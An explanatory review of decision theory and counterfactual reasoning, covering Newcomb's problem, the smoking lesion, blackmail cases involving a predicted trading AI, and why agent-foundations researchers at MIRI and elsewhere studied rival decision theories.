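# Decision theory and counterfactual reasoning in agent-foundations research on AI alignment

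## What is decision theory, and which problems divide it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal theory of rationality. It concerns only how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, not which values are good or which beliefs are reasonable.

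Most decision theorists agree that an agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. Since 1969 they have disagreed about what this rule means when the agent's choice matches something it doesn't cause, such as a forecast of that choice or the choice of a copy of the agent. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) lead to opposite choices in such cases. The disagreement is about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were different. The same problems and disagreement carry over to agent foundations, the part of AI alignment research that seeks a mathematical account of agents, their beliefs and their choices.

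### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student is the agent, and studying and not studying are the options. Each option can end in a pass or a fail, so there are four possible outcomes. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose the student assigns 100 to passing without studying, 90 to passing after studying, 10 to failing without studying, and 0 to failing after studying.

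These numbers mean something fairly definite. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured strength of preference with lotteries. A utility of 90 says that the student would be equally content with that outcome for certain and with a gamble that gives the best outcome 90% of the time and the worst 10% of the time. (The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature.)

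An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If the student passes with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.5 otherwise, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81. Not studying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so the student should study.

One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. A student who reasons from dominance would wrongly conclude that they shouldn't study. They would argue that they will either pass or fail, and that in both cases studying is wasted effort, so not studying is 10 points better. The argument fails because studying affects whether the student passes. A closely related argument is much harder to dismiss.

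### Two readings of "if"

In symbols, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a centre of agent-foundations research. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present the rival theories as different interpretations of that "if", with everything else in the formula shared.

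EDT reads it as ordinary conditional probability. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*, and the agent chooses the act that maximises

E(U | Act = *a*).

In effect, the agent picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed. This formula is undefined for any act to which the agent gives probability zero, because it would require dividing by zero.

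CDT is for people who think that news is the wrong thing to want from an act. Toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads. That is evidence that the next toss will land heads as well, yet the first toss does nothing to the second. On the causal view an agent should count only what its act does, and so should maximise

E(U | do(Act = *a*)).

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and is easiest to understand with a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Intervening on a node means cutting every arrow that runs into it, setting it to the chosen value, and recomputing only what lies downstream. Everything upstream keeps its original probability. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. Each variable has an equation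 that gives its value from its causes, and an intervention deletes the act's equation and replaces the act with a constant in all the others.

The exam example shows the difference in numbers. Suppose half of all students are keen, and that keenness affects both how likely a student is to study and how likely he is to pass. Keen students study 80% of the time and the others 20%. Keen students pass with probability 0.95 if they study and 0.7 if they do not; the others pass with probability 0.7 and 0.45. The student does not know whether he is keen. Among students who study, 80% are keen, so the probability of a pass conditional on studying is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9. Conditional on not studying, it is 0.5, as before. If we cut the arrow from keenness to studying, the chance of being keen stays at one half whatever the student does, and the probabilities of a pass become 0.825 and 0.575.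 Expected utility is then 74.25 for studying and 61.75 for not studying. The conditional probabilities gave 81 and 55, which overstated the benefit of studying because studying is also a sign of being keen.

The recommendation stays the same in this example, as it usually does. The two formulas give the same values whenever every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from the act's effects, and the same act often comes out best even when that condition fails. This is partly why the debate has had to rely on such odd cases. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle it.

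CDT was first formulated using counterfactuals rather than graphs. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting utilities by the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do *A*, then *S* would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, published in 1978 and reprinted as Gibbard and Harper (1981). They start from the thought that a rational person considers what would happen if he performed each act. They distinguish an act's "value", how welcome the news of it would be, from its "utility", how effectively it would get the agent what it wants.

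Lewis's 1981 version drops the counterfactuals from the formula. It divides the possibilities into hypotheses *K*, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts, and sets EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*K* and *A*). The weights P(*K*) are the same for every act, so an act is not treated as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Pearl's version achieves this by cutting arrows. Brian Skyrms had published a closely related formula in 1980. These versions can give different answers in special cases, but they agree on the problems that follow.

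### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that started the dispute, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor has a long record of correct forecasts, and the agent knows all of this.

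| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and utility equals dollars. Conditional on one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01, so the expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent should therefore take one box according to the evidential formula.

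The causal calculation uses a graph in which the agent's predisposition (whatever the predictor picked up on) has arrows to the act and to the forecast, and the forecast has an arrow to the contents of the box. No arrow runs from the act to the forecast, because the forecast came earlier. The calculation removes the arrow into the act, so the probability that the box is full is the same number *p* whichever option the agent considers. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *p*. This is the student's dominance argument again, but here the act does not affect the state of the world.

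Nozick observed that someone who accepts the dominance argument for taking both boxes fully expects to leave with $1,000, and still thinks that choice is best. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner printed this observation, with Nozick's other comments on readers' letters about the puzzle, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The rest proposed ways to cheat or thought the set-up impossible. A 2020 survey of philosophers, reported in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, found a small lean the other way, with 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one.

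Lewis (1979) pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, one-boxing has a conditional expectation of *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal at *q* = 0.5005, and one-boxing has the higher expectation when *q* is above that.

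Neal (2026) builds on this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, arguing that two-boxing is plainly right when a moderately accurate predictor relies on statistical patterns in people's answers. Such a predictor could work today. Neal thinks a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts. Assuming a simulated mind is conscious, participants then cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation. If they might be the simulation, their choice can causally affect what goes into the box, so even CDT favours taking one box. Neal acknowledges the worry that this changes the problem, since the choice is no longer certain to come after the prediction.

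### The smoking lesion

Followers of EDT leave Newcomb's problem with the million, so many people would side with EDT if there were no other cases. The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms, counts against EDT. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and it cannot tell whether it has the lesion.

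Gibbard and Harper saw that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. The lesion corresponds to the predisposition, cancer to the empty box, and smoking to taking both boxes. If the agent treats smoking as a reliable sign of the lesion, the expected values are again $990,000 conditional on refraining and $11,000 conditional on smoking. An EDT agent therefore gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid learning that it probably has the lesion. A CDT agent cuts the causal arrow from lesion to smoking, finds smoking $1,000 better at any probability of cancer, and smokes. Nearly everyone agrees with the CDT agent in this case.

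Nozick had used a case with the same structure in 1969. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its bearers towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that becoming an academic would show that he probably has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". He concluded that a correlation between acts and states does not override dominance unless the acts influence the states. But he also warned against simply applying the answer from a clear case to a hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may be a reason to decide it differently.

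As evidence against EDT, the lesion is weaker than it looks. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" starts from the fact that the lesion affects the choice by way of a craving. An agent that notices the craving already has the bad news, and the act of smoking then adds nothing to it, so an EDT agent can smoke with a clear conscience. (The same defence, carried over to Newcomb's problem, yields a version of EDT that takes both boxes, which not every friend of EDT will welcome.)

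The correlation is also problematic. Sjölander notes that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, the lesion would have no effect on who smokes, so the population must contain people who decide in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are critics of EDT, call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it. They think other cases show the same fault in EDT more clearly, but the smoking lesion is still the standard illustration.

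### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who are kept apart each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one variant, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, facing the same choice in another room. With Lewis's payoffs, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

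An EDT agent is sure that, conditional on its cooperating, the copy cooperates too, so it expects $1,000,000. Conditional on defecting, it expects $1,000, so it cooperates. A CDT agent treats the probability that the copy cooperates as fixed, since nothing passes between the rooms, and defects for the extra $1,000. The copy does the same, and each gets $1,000.

The table is Newcomb's table, and Lewis argued that the resemblance goes all the way down. In his telling, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* declines the thousand. For either of them the situation is then:

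1. I am offered a thousand, to take or leave.
2. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you do not take your thousand.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two points, but its third reads "if and only if it is predicted that I do not take my thousand". Lewis argues that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided some process produces a result that could have served as one. The best such process is to build a replica of me, put it in a replica of my predicament and watch what it does. The replica may be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, and it can be a rather poor one, given the 0.5005 threshold. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, namely you. Point three of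 the prisoner's dilemma is therefore a special case of point three of Newcomb's problem, and the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

Lewis would take the thousand in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, no matter how alike the players are. He stressed that the two problems are equivalent because people like to dismiss Newcomb's problem as too strange to teach anything, whereas prisoner's dilemmas are, in his words, "deplorably common in real life". Neal doubts that the analogy is so close, but agrees with Lewis about what to do.

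### What a choice brings about

The three cases separate what an act causes from what it indicates. In ordinary life the two go together closely enough that nobody needs to say which one should guide a decision. Causal theorists think it should obviously be what the act causes. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 paper, accuses the noncausal theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", which fairly describes what the man who takes up baseball is doing.

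Holding the other choice fixed is harder to justify when an agent faces its own copy. To find that defection pays $1,000 more, the agent has to compare outcomes with the copy's choice held fixed, which means giving weight to a case where two exact copies in identical rooms choose differently. If the copying is perfect, that case never happens. J. Howard Sobel argues that certainty changes nothing in the version of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, because a one-boxer who leaves with $1 million still *would have done* better by taking both boxes. His reply is consistent, but it depends on that counterfactual, and an opponent can say that if the agent had taken both boxes, an infallible predictor would have left one of them empty.

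Yudkowsky and Soares add a test that suggests the lesion and the predictor differ, even though the sums match. Before the predictor has examined it, a CDT agent will accept an offer to bind itself to taking one box, because doing so causes the million to be there. It will refuse an offer to bind itself never to smoke, because that would have no effect on the lesion.

Sjölander reaches a related result by supposing that a policy-maker could set the decision theory of a whole population. With the payoffs above, and a predictor accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, a population of EDT agents ends up richer than one of CDT agents if switching from CDT to EDT lowers the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than 0.001. If the predictor uses only traits like age and education, which the switch doesn't change, the CDT population does better. So a way of deciding can have effects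 that the single act does not. Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to take one box and also to smoke. It does this by having the agent suppose a different output for its decision procedure, whereas a CDT agent supposes only a different movement of its body.

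## Why did alignment researchers take up decision theory?

Philosophers had argued about Newcomb's problem for forty years before it was taken up by alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Part of the appeal was that predictors and exact copies are less far-fetched for an AI than for a person, because anyone can copy a program, and anyone who has its source code can try to predict what it will do. But the researchers' main reason was that they wanted to build or direct a reasoning machine, and they found that nobody could say exactly what it means for such a machine to choose well.

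### From LessWrong to *Embedded Agency*

The early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. On 19 March, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives the agent a much larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid. An agent that has seen the coin land the first way gains nothing by paying. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* points out that EDT and CDT agents both refuse then, though either would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

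In August 2009, the programmer Wei Dai asked readers of *Towards a New Decision Theory* to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sense data, and it has to choose an output string Y. Telling it to run S doesn't help, because the question is what S should be. The set-up also makes copies easy to imagine, since any other machine with the same S and X will produce the same Y. Dai's proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a complete plan for everything the agent might observe.

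Dai wrote the post partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory, "timeless decision theory", soon. Yudkowsky soon responded with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), in which he says that an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the abstract computation it carries out. Longterm Wiki dates the theory to 2010 and adds that UDT and functional decision theory (FDT) replaced it because an agent following it refuses to pay in Nesov's problem. Dai later applied UDT to other puzzles. LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory* lists posts on memory loss and on anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer.

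The leaders of Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), originally meant to build a safe superhuman AI themselves. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai recalls opposing this plan, starting in 2004. The plan helps explain the interest in decision theory, because people who expect to write an AI's decision-making code need to know what that code should do.

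By 2014 decision theory had a fixed place in MIRI's research agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying good goals, and making sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Decision theory was one of four topics under the first challenge. The others were how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should handle logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that already follow from what it knows), and how it can reason about agents smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few other people were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI.

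Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, gave decision theory a more basic role. They compare two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and can hold all of it in his mind. For him the game is a function from button presses to results, and he only has to find the best input. In symbols, he computes

arg max *f*(*a*),

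the action *a* with the highest score *f*(*a*). Emmy is an embedded agent, part of the world she is trying to change. She has no such function, because her choice is just another fact about the world.

Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Theorists have no comparable theory for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant use "decision theory" for the problem of what it means for her to pick the best action. They treat it as one of four overlapping parts of embedded agency, along with modelling a world larger than oneself, delegating to smarter successors, and preventing an agent's own parts from working against it.

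### An ideal to approximate

MIRI's first argument for studying decision theory starts from the limits of testing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm found a way to use the tracks on the circuit board as a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. The paper argues that smarter systems will have more such tricks available, so designers need to know why an algorithm should choose well in situations that nobody has tested.

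To justify confidence in an algorithm, alignment researchers need a precise statement of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why it should solve it. The explanation has to wait until there is an algorithm, but work on the problem statement can start earlier. Soares and Fallenstein use chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because in chess, unlike in a calculation, no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play ideally by following every possible line of moves to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the best first move. The tree of moves is far too large for any computer to build, but it defines the ideal that a practical program approximates. Without that definition, it would be hard to justify confidence in a program that takes shortcuts.

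Telling an AI to maximise expected utility does not fully define the best decision, because there are competing interpretations of what would happen if the AI took a given action. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that anyone who cannot formally define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to write heuristics for finding it in practice.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that engineers have often built things that worked before anyone had a theory of them. They claim only that some theory has to come first where mistakes could kill people. The chess analogy also depends on decision-making in general having an ideal solution as neat as Shannon's. That is not obvious, since chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning.

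### Choosing the right function

In 2018, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued more broadly that counterfactual reasoning is central to general intelligence, however that intelligence is produced, because an agent that plans must compare what would happen under several actions, though it will take only one. Evolution produced brains that deal with probabilities before anyone understood probability theory, and engineers might likewise build a general AI by trial and error. But Bensinger thought they would then be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to trace a fault to its root cause. In his view, understanding counterfactual reasoning would help them plan, just as knowing the law of gravity helps rocket engineers plan even though they spend little of their time on it.

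Bensinger quoted Soares's mathematical version of the argument. Let *f* be a function that takes an AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe is if the AI takes it. The AI has to find an action that makes *f* large. Nobody can compute *f* exactly, so the search requires good reasoning under logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to pick the right *f*, since EDT and CDT give different functions.

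An AI that is very good at maximising the wrong function *f* will reliably find the wrong actions, so better search can't fix the problem. Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar point about Pearl's causal reasoning. It seemed powerful enough to support a smarter-than-human system, but they thought a system that used it could systematically act badly even if it was otherwise aligned with human interests.

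### Two blackmail problems

Soares and Fallenstein describe one case where EDT goes wrong and another where CDT does. Both involve a stock-trading AI and an honest researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly.

In the first case, the AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is one and the AI will refuse. The demand explains this rule, so the AI can conclude that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays, though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that pays will get the demand 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or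 $100.2 million. An agent that refuses, as a CDT agent does, has an expected loss of $0.6 million.

In the second case, the researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, it stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI can stop it. The researcher will release it only if the AI is going to pay, so an AI that would refuse never faces the virus. A CDT agent would pay after the release, because paying is cheaper than the crash. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

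Soares and Fallenstein use these cases to argue for a new theory. Bensinger draws a more general lesson, that such anomalies reveal holes in the current understanding of good reasoning. It is debatable how much the virus case counts against CDT, because a causal theorist can say that paying is the right choice once the virus is out, and that the AI is unlucky to be predictable.

### What the research was not for

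In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein were looking for an ideal procedure "suitable for approximation by artificial systems". They wanted a standard for judging designs, as Shannon's game tree is for chess programs, none of which contains the whole tree. This aim gives some basis to a common misreading, that MIRI planned to choose a decision theory and program AI systems to follow it. Bensinger denied that this was the plan. He said that it would be fine for correct reasoning to arise in an AI implicitly, as long as the system was safe and its designers could still see the properties that mattered for alignment.

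Benson-Tilsen's *Desiderata for decision theory* extends the purpose of decision theory to systems that make no decisions of their own. Any useful AI works out facts about how people can reach their goals, so someone must have directed its reasoning towards those goals. Benson-Tilsen thinks decision theory should explain how to direct that reasoning, but grants that people might be able to build capable, aligned AI without a deeper theory.

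Dai was less hopeful than MIRI about finding a definitive theory. Dai (2019), in *On the purposes of decision theory research*, gives four reasons to do the research anyway:

- to learn about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, including whether real progress in decision theory is possible;
- to understand how AI could fail because of flawed decision procedures;
- to make progress on related puzzles such as free will, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty;
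- to give human rationality firmer foundations.

Dai also says the research is not meant to supply a correct decision theory to program or train into a superintelligent AI, or to help show that an AI has no decision-theoretic flaws. Any theory people come up with might have a weakness that other agents could exploit. Nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, so even a long search could not rule out remaining flaws. Dai would therefore want a superintelligent AI to be able to find and fix these flaws itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* likewise argues that people can delegate understanding decision theory to AI.

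A reader objected that most of Dai's reasons would support many other kinds of research. Dai replied that the post wasn't meant to rank decision theory against other subjects, but added that it seemed more tractable than most philosophy. Dai's reasoning was that a decision theory has to solve many problems at once, so it is easier to tell when someone has made progress. Dai conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years might count against this.

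### The questions to settle

The research was meant to answer six main questions.

1. *What are an embedded agent's alternatives?* A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so a theory has to say which others it "could" take. This is harder when the boundary of the agent is unclear, as when a program runs across several machines.

2. *What stays fixed when the agent considers an alternative?* If a program will output "left", then supposing that it outputs "right" means changing something else, such as its hardware, its code or a fact of mathematics. CDT changes one node in a causal graph. But a real program's action comes from a great many transistors, and a graph that leaves them out may miss the fact that one option needs enough computation to overheat the machine.

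3. *Should it choose acts or policies?* In the virus case, paying is the cheaper act once the virus is out, but refusing is the better policy.

4. *Which other computations change with its choice?* An exact copy must do whatever the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens if the other program runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time.

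5. *How should agents that predict one another act?* An AI might find itself in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict it with 90% accuracy. Suppose each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the programmers do whatever they predict the AI will do, the AI can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it defects. CDT still tells it to defect.

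6. *Which theory would a self-modifying agent keep?* A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather turn itself into a one-boxer beforehand. LessWrong warns that self-modification is risky, which makes an agent with a reason to attempt it less safe. Benson-Tilsen thinks it isn't hard to build an agent that would keep its own theory, and that the challenge is to find a natural theory with this property, one that people can interpret.

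Progress on one question may help with the others. Benson-Tilsen treats cooperation, coordination and resistance to blackmail as special cases of the fourth question, and suspects that solving many of the problems mainly requires the right counterfactuals.

### Building agents and judging acts

Academic decision theorists mostly study what makes a choice rational, whereas MIRI's researchers usually start from the question of which agent someone should build.

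The twin prisoner's dilemma shows why the answers can differ. Suppose an AI will play against an exact copy of itself, with the payoffs in the fifth question above. If its programmer can change one of the two programs after the copying, Soares and Fallenstein agree that the programmer should make that one defect, because the other will stay as it is. But a programmer who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate, because both programs will run that code. A programmer who follows CDT will choose well both times, since writing the code causes both programs to act as they do. But if the programs themselves follow CDT, both will defect and get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

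Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. Someone who believes that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness may still advise people to keep their promises without calculating each time. Similarly, a philosopher can believe that taking both boxes is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem and still build an AI that takes one. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, says that FDT's supporters are mostly looking for the best decision procedure. Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria of rightness, so MacAskill finds it odd to compare FDT with them as a rival.

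In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz published a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's work to explain why it has trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy. One obstacle is that Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how well its followers do, a test many causal theorists reject. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that irrational people will get rich if a predictor rewards irrationality, but that this doesn't make them rational.

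Bensinger replied that what makes a decision good can't depend on whether a brain or a computer makes it, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He also pointed to philosophers who judge theories by their results. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational only if the agent could not expect to do better with another. Philosophers also disagree about what decision theory is for. Weatherson argues in *The End of Decision Theory* that it aims to describe how an idealised decider decides, to help explain real behaviour, and that people shouldn't try to imitate this decider.

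Designers can't foresee every situation a machine will face and write the best response to each, so at some point the machine has to work out for itself what would happen if it acted differently. Designers then face the same questions about counterfactuals as decision theorists. It may still not matter much to them which criterion of rightness is correct, since causal theorists and their critics can agree on which machine to build for Newcomb's problem.

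Judging agents by their results also requires deciding which situations count. A predictor could give a million dollars to every agent that follows CDT and nothing to the rest, but the CDT agents' success would be little evidence that CDT is a good theory. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks for the best results only in "fair" problems, where an agent's success depends only on its actions. Supporters of one-boxing consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. A causal theorist can object that the million depends on what the agent was like before it acted.

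## Why not build in a standard theory and let the AI correct it?

Someone could accept that CDT and EDT sometimes go wrong and still see no need for a new theory. An AI clever enough to be dangerous should also be able to notice that its way of choosing loses money and rewrite its own code to fix this. Its makers could start it on CDT, which already underlies much work in statistics and economics, and let it correct the theory itself.

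Soares and Fallenstein reject this proposal. They argue that a CDT agent would repair only some of its faults, and that anyone with a copy of its original code could exploit the rest. Their argument builds on the two blackmail problems described earlier, in which a predictor makes money from an agent because the agent follows a standard theory.

### Evidential blackmail

EDT agents go wrong in a problem called evidential blackmail, in which a trading AI faces a possible scandal. A researcher follows a rule for when to demand money, and this rule leads to four possible cases.

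| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | No demand, loses $150 million | Demand, loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that refuses | Demand, loses $150 million | No demand, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Both agents run the same risk of a scandal, which costs them $0.6 million on average. The other $99.6 million goes to the researcher.

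Before the demand arrives, paying and the scandal are independent. But the demand arrives only if there is no scandal and the agent pays, or there is a scandal and the agent refuses, so P(scandal | demand, pay) = 0 and P(scandal | demand, refuse) = 1. An EDT agent therefore pays.

Eells's tickle defence, which lets an EDT agent smoke in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't work against the researcher. It assumes that the bad thing influences the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the agent can observe these. Even if the AI knows its own desires and code perfectly, payment is still a certain sign that there is no scandal, because the correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about XOR blackmail, a version in which the demand is for $1,000 and the feared harm is $1,000,000 of termite damage.

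The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed another way to rescue EDT, called ratification. An act is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it once it was sure of having chosen it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an EDT agent that is sure it will pay still prefers to pay. It reliably refuses only if it initially gives paying a probability of zero, and so cannot calculate a value for paying. Someone else would have to work out the best act and convince the agent that it will perform it. Following the philosopher James Joyce, they deny that a theory that needs such help could be the correct account of rational choice.

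Critics of EDT can make the same complaint without a predictor. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) imagine a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture him. They put him through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. The light is red with probability 0.9 if he is to be tortured and 0.1 if not. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, regardless of how the coin landed. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

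If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may have rigged the red light he sees, so it is weaker evidence of torture, and the probability falls to between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent pays the dollar to get this lower probability, even though the coin has already landed. CDT and FDT agents don't pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their calculations depend on a disputed view of how people should treat evidence when they may have lost their memory. On a rival view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, and paying is then no better news for him. Isaacs and Levinstein also think a ratification rule would plausibly change EDT's answer, though they distrust such rules because the rules sometimes forbid every option. Their case is therefore less secure than evidential blackmail, but it doesn't require anyone with an unusual ability to predict.

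### Counterfactual blackmail

CDT agents refuse to pay in evidential blackmail, because paying has no effect on the scandal. They do pay in the virus case, called counterfactual blackmail, because $100 million is less than the loss of at least $150 million that paying prevents. The researcher releases the virus only when sure that the agent will pay.

A CDT agent's payment cannot affect the release, so the agent ignores the release when it compares the two losses. But the researcher decided on the release by predicting the result of this comparison.

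Schwarz, the causal theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's work, still thinks paying is right in such cases. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he imagines a victim who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He says refusing would be insane, because someone who already faces blackmail can't choose not to face it.

### Two boxes for sale

That defence is less convincing if the agent could walk away without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or none. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both sides believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

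Whichever box the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing money. It is worth $0.75 on average, so the buyer loses an average of $0.25. An EDT agent expects this loss and buys nothing.

A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is a half or more. An even chance of $3 is worth $1.50, so the agent expects to gain at least $0.50 and buys a box. Once it has paid, it believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

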